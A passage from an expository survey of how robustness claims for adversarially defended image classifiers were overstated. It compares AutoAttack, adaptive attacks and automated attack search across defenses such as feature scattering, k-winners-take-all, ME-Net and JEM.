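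Tramèr and colleagues tried to separate the effect of logit scale from the effect of the loss. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%, whereas aiming directly at each wrong centre in turn reduced it to under 0.5%. Division may have helped so little partly because a large constant makes the probabilities of all the wrong classes nearly equal, so the gradient pulls the features towards nine centres at once.

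A targeted attack by Pang and colleagues also aimed at a wrong centre, but it still left the larger network with 34.4% accuracy. Trying every wrong class probably accounts for some of the difference. The mismatched loss explains the reported figure better than the scale of the logits does, but their scale explains why a standard cross-entropy test would have been even more misleading.

In the adversarially trained version, the gradients did not vanish on most images, so cross-entropy gave the attack a direction, but not a very good one. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy from 80.89% to 57.07%, close to the reported 55.0%, but targeted DLR reduced it to 43.50%. The reported figure was therefore 11.5 points too high. In the designers' comparison, the new loss beat softmax cross-entropy with the same adversarial training by only 1.1 points. The error is about ten times that advantage,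 so the comparison is not evidence that the new loss helped.

### A mapping based on distance

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suspected that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They added blocks that compare a layer's features with learned reference points and output values of the form

exp(−β · D)

where D is a learned measure of distance and β is a learned width. Far from a reference point this function is almost flat, so a small change to the features should have little effect. The network passes these values on together with the original features.

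Unlike Pang and colleagues, they trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy attack used the training loss, but it still failed on many images. With cross-entropy, a single run of Auto-PGD left 30.50% accuracy, and the six PGD versions, with five starting points each, left between 20.23% and 20.61%. Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and every PGD version on the Carlini-Wagner loss left 0.00%.

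Saturation of the softmax function on about a fifth of the images is a more likely cause of the failure than the flat parts of the new function. Flat parts would weaken the gradients of the logits themselves, and so would also hinder the Carlini-Wagner loss. That loss broke every image, so the logit gradients must have been usable. Croce and Hein's published rescaling test covers only the model by Atzmon and colleagues, so saturation remains an inference here.

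Saturation accounts for at most the last 20 points of the 64.25-point drop. The reported 64.25% came from a momentum attack with only ten iterations. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also ran PGD for 40 iterations, but with a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and it left 81.57%. They even ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful change, with no fixed limit. It left 98.79% after 50 iterations. Under the 2019 guidelines, an unlimited attack that fails is faulty, and this one had probably stopped too early. (Pang and colleagues gave the same type of attack 1,000 iterations in each of nine rounds.)

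The paper also reports several checks for gradient masking. One-step attacks did no better than iterative ones, larger changes fooled the network more often, and an attack without exact gradients left accuracy at 70.92%, higher than the best gradient-based attack did. The defense passed all of these checks, but the gradient-free attack in the original test was too weak to serve as one. Square Attack alone later reduced the defense's accuracy to 0.00%.

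## How did unreliable or random gradients hide adversarial examples?

A gradient can be far from zero and still fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples. This happened with six of the 13 models that had large drops. Five were trained with altered forms of adversarial training, and the sixth was the k-winners-take-all network. Randomized defenses add another difficulty because their gradient changes every time the attacker computes it.

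### Four changes to adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks every batch of training images, so using a one-step attack instead of PGD would save a lot of time. But a network trained on one-step attacks can learn to read the correct answer from the pattern of the perturbation, a failure known as label leaking. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained one such network that correctly classified 99.1% of images altered by the same one-step attack, but only 55.2% of unmodified images and none of the images altered by seven steps of PGD.

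Their own method kept the single step but started it from a random point and aimed it at the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class with the highest probability. It also altered the labels. A label is normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Bilateral adversarial training takes a share s away from the correct class and divides it among the wrong ones. With ten classes, wrong class j gets

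yⱼ = (s / 9) · (vⱼ − v_min + γ) / (v_mean − v_min + γ), where vⱼ = −log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the network's probability for class j, v_min and v_mean are the lowest and average v among the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The least likely classes get the largest shares of s, and the most confusing class gets almost nothing. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, each gets s/9, as in an older technique called label smoothing. Wang and Zhang chose s so that the correct class's label was nine times the largest of the others. In the equal case, the label for a picture of a truck is 0.5 for truck and about 0.056 for each other class.

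They had noticed that adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients than ordinary ones (an average squared length of 3.8, compared with 395), and they designed the method to make gradients small. They argued that gradient-based attacks would then probably fail however many steps they took. But a gradient can be small at the image itself and large a short distance away, so we would also expect small gradients from gradient masking.

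The same two researchers later left labels out of the attack altogether. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, altered a whole batch of images together so as to maximise

D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(fᵢ, f′ⱼ))

where fᵢ is the network's output just before the softmax for original image i, f′ⱼ is the same for altered image j, and Tᵢⱼ is how much of image i is matched with image j. D is the cost of the cheapest matching between the two batches. If an altered image merely ends up where another original image was, the matching can pair those two at little cost, so the attack has to spread the batch out. Each training round took one step of size ε from a random start and then trained on the altered images, with label smoothing of 0.5.

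Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation, which moves each image towards an image from another class, also smooths the labels. Kim and Wang's sensible adversarial learning instead stops altering an image once the loss passes a threshold. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of stopping when the probability of the correct class is 0.7.

### Warning signs

Some results in the original papers already looked odd. On CIFAR-10, the feature-scattering network kept 68.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy but 60.6% when the attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss. A network that Zhang and Wang trained with standard adversarial training kept 44.8% and 45.4%. The feature-scattering network's gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where it kept 46.2% and 30.6%. On a dataset of house numbers, its accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when the cross-entropy attack went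 from 20 to 100 steps, so 20 steps were clearly too few.

The bilateral paper has a similar gap. Croce and Hein list 66.9% as its higher claim, which matches a 20-step test on cross-entropy. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, Wang and Zhang measured 60.3% after 200 steps and 59.3% after 1,000. Starting from 59.3%, the drop under AutoAttack is about 32 points instead of 40, which is still one of the largest.

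Both papers tested for gradient masking with adversarial examples made on other networks. One feature-scattering network, for instance, kept about 80% accuracy on examples made on another such network. Because these examples did less damage than the white-box attacks, the researchers concluded that the defenses' gradients were sound. But this check only detects masking so severe that examples from other networks do more damage than the white-box attack.

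The table shows Croce and Hein's results for each separate attack in AutoAttack on the five models and, for comparison, on the model by Mądry and colleagues.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
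| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, lower claim | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, higher claim | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered the five models' accuracy by 21 to 40 points and the Mądry model's by half a point. Targeted DLR lowered accuracy further than untargeted DLR did, by 7 to 12 points on the five models and 1.75 points on the Mądry model. The attacks used different amounts of computation, with one run per image for cross-entropy, five for untargeted DLR and nine for targeted DLR. However, five cross-entropy runs lowered the five models' accuracy by only about two points more than one run did.

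Another sign is that PGD worked best on these five models with the extreme step size of 2ε. With the cross-entropy loss, raising the step size of plain PGD from ε/4 to 2ε lowered their accuracy by 5.6 to 9.5 points. With the DLR loss, the same change lowered the accuracy of the two bilateral models by about 14 and 16 points.

Saturated logits are an unlikely cause here. Label smoothing of 0.5 trains a network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.5, so the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by only about 2.2. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes only when the gap is much larger.

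### When one half of the loss drowns out the other

Ma and colleagues looked for the explanation in the Carlini-Wagner loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. For some colour values the two parts have opposite signs, and the attack follows the larger one. They call a model's gradients imbalanced when one part outweighs the other nearly everywhere and sends the attack in a poor direction.

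They illustrate this with a single-number input, currently 0, that an attacker may change to any value from −2 to 2. The correct class's score falls steeply as the input increases, so the combined gradient leads the attacker to 2, where the classifier is still correct. The wrong class's score rises as the input decreases, and at −2 it exceeds the correct class's score. An attacker who ignored the correct class's score would have found the adversarial example at −2.

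To measure the imbalance, they take only the colour values where the two parts disagree and sort them by which part is larger. They add up the size of the combined gradient in each group, giving r₁ and r₂, and define

gradient imbalance ratio = max( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ )

A ratio of 1 means neither part dominates. The ratio was much higher for some of the altered training methods than for standard adversarial training, but it doesn't predict robustness. One defense had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial learning but was about 11 points more robust. The ratio describes the gradient at one point, and it can fall as the attack proceeds.

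A more direct test was to run 20 steps of PGD on each part of the loss separately, with the same step size. Against standard adversarial training, either part alone was a weaker attack than the full loss, as expected. But against the four altered methods, raising the wrong logit alone was stronger than the full loss. Cross-entropy did about as well as lowering the correct logit alone, so the wrong classes contributed almost nothing to its direction.

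The formula for the cross-entropy gradient suggests why. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the nine wrong classes have equal shares of the rest, the gradient is

∇ₓ L = 0.5 · ( average of the nine ∇zᵢ − ∇zₖ )

The gradients for the nine wrong classes point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, while the correct class's gradient keeps its full size. The attack therefore mostly lowers the correct class's logit without raising the logit of any particular wrong class.

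Their margin decomposition attack separates the two parts. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the highest wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between restarts. For the other 80, it uses the full Carlini-Wagner loss. The step size starts at 2ε in both stages and shrinks gradually to zero.

| Model | PGD | Margin decomposition | Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR | AutoAttack |
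|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 37.53% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 37.29% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.61% | 39.91% | 35.94% | 34.19% |
| Bilateral (another network) | 61.20% | 39.39% | 38.55% | 36.61% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.52% | 44.45% |

The bilateral network in this table trained with a limit of 8/255, whereas the two that Croce and Hein tested trained with 4/255.

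Margin decomposition reduced the four altered models' accuracy to 21 to 28 points below what PGD had left. Splitting the loss explains only part of that gap, because PGD took steps of ε/10. In Croce and Hein's tests, changing only the step size from ε/10 to 2ε lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy by ten points. More computation with ordinary step sizes lowered it much less. On a sample of 1,000 images, the network still had 64.10% accuracy after 100 restarts of 400 steps each.

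AutoAttack already dealt with most of the problem. Its targeted attack with the DLR loss beat untargeted margin decomposition on all five models. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, the combined figures in the table changed by at most 0.4 points.

The DLR loss probably works well on these models because it pays little attention to the correct class when the wrong ones are nearly level. For an image that the classifier still gets right, differentiating the untargeted loss gives these weights on the two logits:

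- correct class: −( z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎ ) / ( zₖ − z₍₃₎ )²
- strongest rival: 1 / ( zₖ − z₍₃₎ )

Ignoring the sign, the DLR loss's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit, divided by its gradient with respect to the runner-up's, is (z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎) / (zₖ − z₍₃₎), where zₖ is the correct class's logit and z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the second- and third-largest logits. With logits of 3 for truck, 1 for car and 0.9 for ship, the ratio is 0.1/2.1, so slightly lowering the truck logit changes the loss about 5% as much as raising the car logit by the same amount. In the Carlini-Wagner loss, the two changes have equal effects. This difference would help explain why DLR was more than 20 points stronger than the Carlini-Wagner loss on one bilateral model, which softmax saturation could not explain. It is only part of the explanation, since the best PGD versions with the two losses differed by just two points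 on the feature-scattering network.

### Label smoothing

Three of the four methods smoothed or otherwise spread out the labels. To test label smoothing by itself, Ma and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture with and without smoothing of 0.5.

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
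| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing appeared to add 11 points to an undefended network and 6 to an adversarially trained one. Under margin decomposition, both gains disappeared.

Wang and Zhang made a very similar comparison in the bilateral paper but interpreted it the opposite way. Adding their altered labels to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 47.6% to 53.2%, which they took as further evidence that the labels improved robustness. With one-step training aimed at the most confusing class, ordinary label smoothing raised this accuracy from 43.4% to 53.3%. The larger gain fits Ma and colleagues' view that strong adversarial training partly counteracts the imbalance by pushing training images towards particular wrong classes.

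Even so, an effect of 6 or 10 points is too small to explain overstatements of more than 20 points. The way these methods chose their training images must also have contributed, but nobody has separated the two effects for all four methods.

Kim and Wang's method reached a similar result without smoothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that stopping at a fixed probability also pushes the network towards equal scores for the wrong classes. They make the same argument about the defense by Ding and colleagues, which stops altering an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. That model's reported robust accuracy fell by only 5.74 points, but it too had a large gap between its accuracy under untargeted DLR (50.26%) and targeted DLR (41.74%).

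Ma and colleagues also tested the combination of image-like gradients and one-step adversarial training, for which Chan and colleagues had reported 46.7% accuracy under attack. Their own implementation was 19.36% accurate under a longer PGD run and 16.55% accurate under AutoAttack. Their network may differ from the original, but if the two are similar, most of the overstatement came from the original test being too short.

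### Why the usual checks found nothing

Ma and colleagues ran the standard checks for masked gradients on the four altered methods, and all four passed. PGD beat the one-step attack, and it fooled the networks every time when the size of the change was effectively unlimited. Examples made on an undefended network succeeded on only about 10% of images. They tried 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images that had survived PGD and found no adversarial example. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the outputs did slightly worse than PGD.

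That last result depended on the choice of black-box attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, Square Attack left the feature-scattering network with 59.12% accuracy, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 62.03% even with five starting points. Square Attack was also stronger on the adversarial-interpolation model and on the bilateral model with the higher claimed accuracy. A tester with a stronger black-box attack would therefore have caught the problem in three of the five models. An attack that estimates the gradient of the same loss has the same imbalance, whereas Square Attack uses only whether a random change helped.

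### A network whose output jumps

In the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues, each layer passes on its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer computes 5.00, 3.00 and 2.99 and keeps the largest two. The next layer receives 5.00, 3.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value by 0.02, the next layer receives 5.00, 0 and 3.01 instead. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because the third value had no effect on the output there.

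A real network has thousands of such switches, so each gradient is correct only within a very small region. This probably explains why FAB, which relies on the slope staying the same up to the boundary, found no adversarial examples on this network.

Changing the loss hardly helped the attack, unlike on the five models above. The best PGD version left accuracy at 34.19% with cross-entropy, 34.04% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 33.46% with DLR. Choosing targets didn't help either, as accuracy was 31.27% with untargeted DLR and 32.34% with targeted DLR. New starting points did help, because each one gives the attack different gradients to follow. Going from one start to five lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy from 39.99% to 32.38%, but lowered it by only 0.19 points on the Mądry model.

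Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks here, leaving 20.44% accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave it 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. The standard AutoAttack figure of 18.50% is therefore roughly ten points too high, since the standard error for 500 images is only about 1.2 points. Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy further.

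### Attacking a classifier that changes its answer

The three randomized defenses use randomness in different ways. EnResNet, by Wang and colleagues, averages several networks and adds random noise inside them. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels from the image and reconstructs them before classifying it. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is a classifier that also models what images look like. Before classifying an input, it can take a few noisy steps to move it towards a more typical image. JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10 take zero, one and ten such steps.

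Each pass through such a classifier gives a different gradient. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over several passes on the same image:

g = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(x; θⱼ), k )

where θⱼ stands for the random choices made in pass j. Croce and Hein used m = 20. Suppose the average gradient for one colour value is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A single pass then gives the correct sign about 60% of the time, and an average of 20 passes about 87% of the time.

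The evaluation also adapted Square Attack, which accepted a new square only if it helped on average over 20 passes and ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. FAB was unsuitable because it looks for the smallest successful change and so stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer. It was run only on JEM, where it left accuracy above 60% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 7% to 12% for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy does better here because it keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the first wrong answer, which makes randomness less likely to restore the correct one.

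For each image, the AutoAttack re-evaluation kept the adversarial example that caused the most errors over five runs. The table gives average accuracy over five runs at ε = 8/255.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnResNet | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net, no adversarial training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
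| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |

At the smaller limit of 4/255, JEM-10 fell from 72.6% to 47.97%, JEM-1 from 67.1% to 45.49%, and JEM-0 from 50.8% to 42.55%. ME-Net was so slow that Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images and without Square Attack. An adaptive attack also broke it.

These figures describe a classifier that answers after a single pass. *Stochastic Security*, a 2020 paper on another defense that adds noisy steps, argues for testing the average of many passes instead. It notes that this average is in effect a deterministic classifier, and that an attacker needs enough passes to approximate it before declaring success. Defenders had scored models such as ME-Net and JEM on one pass or a few. If JEM-10 were deployed with a vote over 100 passes, its robust accuracy might therefore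 differ somewhat from the figure in the table.

### Did randomness cause the overstatement?

Randomness might have hidden adversarial examples that a better attack would find, or the models might have been weak and poorly tested. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), examined how much difference randomness makes to an attacker. They repeated published attacks on five defenses using only one gradient sample per step, where the original attacks had averaged 10 to 1,000.

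| Defense | Gradients computed, with averaging | Success | Gradients computed, no averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

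Most of the attacks without averaging needed smaller steps or more of them. A long run of small steps averages out the noise by itself, because errors in one step tend to cancel errors in the next. (The fourth defense is the k-winners-take-all network, which is deterministic, so its result is about jumps in the output and not about chance.)

Averaging gradients over several random samples did help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues added heavy Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and ran targeted attacks. An attack with 100 steps and ten samples per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one with 1,000 steps and one sample per step succeeded on 34.8%.

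But heavy randomness also makes a classifier less accurate, so designers retrain it on randomized images or take a majority vote over many passes. Gao and colleagues proved, for a simple model, that these remedies remove the protection. Each input in the model is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other, and the classifier uses the number's sign to predict the class. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1. For an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, and random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give the following values.

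| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many passes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random shift seems to help. AutoAttack uses the measure in the third column, which shows that the shift only made the classifier worse. Retraining and a vote return the classifier to its starting level. Gao and colleagues' experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues had also concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it.

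Gao and colleagues did not test EnResNet, ME-Net or JEM, but the JEM results allow a rough answer for that defense. Chance has little influence on JEM-0, so Croce and Hein attacked it without averaging, from five starting points, and then tried the same adversarial examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10. By the designers' figures, ten noisy steps added about 28 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack they added only 3.6, even though the adversarial examples were made for JEM-0. The underlying network was weak, and its designers had overestimated its robust accuracy by 13 points even with almost no randomness. The noisy steps then hid much of the remaining weakness from the designers' tests, but attacking the network without those steps exposed it.

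It is still unclear whether random gradients hid adversarial examples in ME-Net and EnResNet. Croce and Hein attacked both defenses only with averaged gradients, so their results don't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of a stronger attack.

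## What did the fixed attacks miss?

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation included four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks in 2020. The table shows robust accuracy before and after each attack. The two teams did not always attack the same network or allow input changes of the same size.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | DenseNet-121, ε = 0.031: 52.4% → 18.50% | ResNet-18, ε = 8/255: 50.0% → 0.16% |
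| ME-Net, no adversarial training | ε = 8/255: 40.8% → 18.2% | ε = 8/255: 35%* → 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | ε = 8/255: 52.8% → 26.3% | ε = 8/255: 50%* → 32% |
| Pang and colleagues 2019 | ε = 0.02: 30.4% → 0.00% | ε = 0.01: 48.4% → 0% |
| Pang and colleagues 2020 | ε = 8/255: 31.4% → 0.00% | ε = 0.031: 24%* → under 0.5% |

The starred figures come from the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues started with. The other starting figures are the designers' own.

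Both methods broke the two defenses by Pang and colleagues. For the 2019 ensemble, the adaptive result is stronger because it needed only half the perturbation limit, but the attack made little use of the defense's design. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 iterations reduced it further to 10%, and running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then broke the remaining images with several runs of a different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

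ME-Net randomly deletes pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. Its designers' main attack ran this step normally but computed gradients as if the step left the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues kept that approximation and averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, which reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. They then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step and could not get its accuracy below 10%, so 15% is probably close to ME-Net's true accuracy under attack.

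On a sample of 1,000 images, AutoAttack reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 18.2%, only about three points above the adaptive attack's result. On the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack reduced accuracy almost six points further than the adaptive attack did. However, ME-Net has several reconstruction methods, and the teams may have tested different ones.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four defenses, which they had broken completely. That fairly describes the k-winners-take-all result. The other defense is presumably ME-Net, though it kept 15% accuracy under their own attack.

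### How the k-winners-take-all network fell to zero

The output of this network jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which values its layers keep. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead as the image changed in a random direction. The lead jumped several times within a change of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, and was almost flat between jumps.

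Gradients don't include these jumps, so they can point the wrong way. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 on every piece, each piece is 0.001 long, and the loss jumps up by 0.003 at the end of each one. An attacker who follows the gradient to raise the loss will always go left. But moving 0.06 to the right lowers the loss by 0.06 along the pieces and raises it by 0.18 at the jumps, so the attacker should go right, for a net gain of 0.12.

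The adaptive attack therefore measured the loss over a wider area. At each step it drew random changes δ with a standard deviation of 8/255 and estimated the direction as

g = Σⱼ [ L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) ] · δⱼ

If the loss is higher at x + δⱼ than at x − δⱼ, the sum moves towards δⱼ; otherwise it moves away. The formula uses only values of the loss, so it includes the jumps. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix averages the network's own gradients, but the text describes differences in the loss.) With 20,000 random changes per step and 100 steps, the attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 0.16% and the ordinary network's from 13.1% to 0%. Adversarial training without the new layers would have produced a far more robust network.

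The attack needs about two million passes per image, roughly 200 times AutoAttack's maximum, so some of its advantage comes from using more computation. On the network that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack also became much stronger with more queries.

The designers had used a weaker black-box test, making adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples usually succeed less than half the time. A defense can therefore keep around 50% accuracy in this test without being robust.

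Croce and Hein attacked a DenseNet-121 and Tramèr and colleagues a ResNet-18, so the two results don't show one network falling from about 19% to 0%. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, gives a closer comparison. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, the one for which they cite the 0.16% result, and measured 5.40% robust accuracy. AutoAttack missed about five points on that network, but its result was already low enough to reject the defense.

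### What the reviewers argued

The adaptive-attack paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, and two of its reviewers cited AutoAttack against its claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. One worried that designers would keep neglecting strong adaptive attacks, on purpose or not, and asked whether the known failures could be turned into a set of automated strategies. The other noted that PGD broke many of the thirteen defenses once it had better settings, which AutoAttack should find by itself, and asked how many of the thirteen really needed a hand-made attack.

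The researchers replied that AutoAttack had not fully broken the k-winners-take-all network and had done worse than their own attack on ME-Net. They had also run it on two more of the thirteen defenses, where it again did worse than their own attacks, but they gave no figures for those two.

They added that AutoAttack suits only standard classifiers. Five of the thirteen defenses are detectors, which can reject an input instead of classifying it, and one of the five works on speech. A sixth defense assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of pixels, a threat model AutoAttack does not cover.

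One of the detectors, by Roth and colleagues, can catch a standard attack even when the attack fools the classifier. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in an unusual way. If an attack stops just past the decision boundary, the noise flips the image's classification. PGD instead keeps altering the image until the classifier is more confident than it would be on a normal photograph. The detector can recognise both kinds of image, and Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255.

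Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. To disguise a truck as a frog, for example, they took a real photograph of a frog and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_frog)‖²

where z is the vector of logits and x′ is the altered truck. The altered image then gets about the same scores as the real frog, so it looks neither too close to the boundary nor too confident. Every such image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. After the attack also averaged over the detector's noise, it caught none.

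The researchers also argued that most of the defenses in AutoAttack's evaluation used adversarial training, which seldom calls for a special attack because the network still classifies images in the usual way. This is true of the standard method, but for five models trained with altered versions of it, the reported robust accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than what AutoAttack measured without any adaptation. The test was therefore useful, although its results are limited in how far they extend to other designs because so many of the defenses used adversarial training.

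AutoAttack broke both defenses by Pang and colleagues as thoroughly as the adaptive attacks did. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defenses, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. An attack that averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 iterations of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Even the attack on the k-winners-take-all network used a general technique that needs no knowledge of the network's internal layers.

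Tramèr and colleagues say that the necessary tools already existed and that the problem was how researchers used them. For several of the thirteen defenses, a fixed test would have measured robustness more accurately than the designers' own evaluation. But it could not have replaced the work on the detectors, where the hard part was deciding what the attack should aim for.

### Searching for the right attack automatically

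The first reviewer had asked for something between a fixed test and a hand-made one, and Yao and colleagues built it the following year. Their tool assembles an attack from parts of earlier adaptive attacks. It can select from eight attack methods and five loss functions and adjust their settings. It can also remove a layer of the network or replace its gradient with an approximation. It changes only a copy of the network, uses that copy to generate images, and then tests the images on the original defense.

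The tool first looks for the changes to the network that most help Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, using earlier results to choose what to try next. It tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and the best of the four becomes the first attack in the sequence. The tool repeats the search on the images that this attack failed to break, normally until it has three attacks.

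Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended models, after extending AutoAttack to handle components without usable gradients. For ten of the models, the tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The table shows some of the results, with CIFAR-10 accuracy adjusted for detectors that reject inputs.

| Defense | ε | AutoAttack | Search | Points gained |
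|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 38.10 |
| Same detector, eight attacks in sequence | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% | 50.77 |
| Image transformations by Guo and colleagues | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | 10.16 |
| k-winners-take-all, no adversarial training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | 8.71 |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | 3.18 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 3.09 |
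| Extra unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% | 0.02 |
| Feature scattering | 8/255 | 36.74% | 37.11% | −0.37 |

The two largest gains needed extra computation. The largest, 50.8 points, came from a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. The second-largest, 47.2 points, was on another k-winners-take-all network, where the discovered attack ran for 2,280 minutes and AutoAttack for 157. With the usual time limit, this gain was only 1.35 points. Without these longer runs, the search would have beaten AutoAttack by at least three points on nine models, and by at most 38.1. Yao and colleagues had built three of the ten models themselves by combining existing defenses.

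On five of the strongest adversarially trained models of the time, the results differed by less than a tenth of a point. Another automatic search, which Yao and colleagues cite, improved on AutoAttack by at most one point on such models. AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarial training were therefore close to those from more flexible attacks, though those attacks used many of the same techniques.

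The results for detectors varied much more. AutoAttack did very badly on the one by Stutz and colleagues but left only about 6% accuracy on two others. On the detector by Hu and colleagues, the search succeeded with a relatively weak version of PGD. This weaker attack worked because it did not make the classifier overconfident, which the detector would have flagged. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defense to 0% with a hand-made attack, so the search did not replace experts. Yao and colleagues say people will still have to invent new kinds of attack, since the tool can only combine the parts it has.

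### A classifier that resisted both kinds of attack

In their reply to the reviewers, the adaptive-attack researchers had also described how to defeat AutoAttack. A designer could take a defense on which FAB and Square Attack fail and add a component that hides gradients from PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) provides a working example of much the same idea.

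Boytsov and colleagues placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, using a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶ and at most one pass through the data. Training a robust classifier on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of passes. The denoiser barely changed the images, so accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, but the gradients became almost useless to an attacker.

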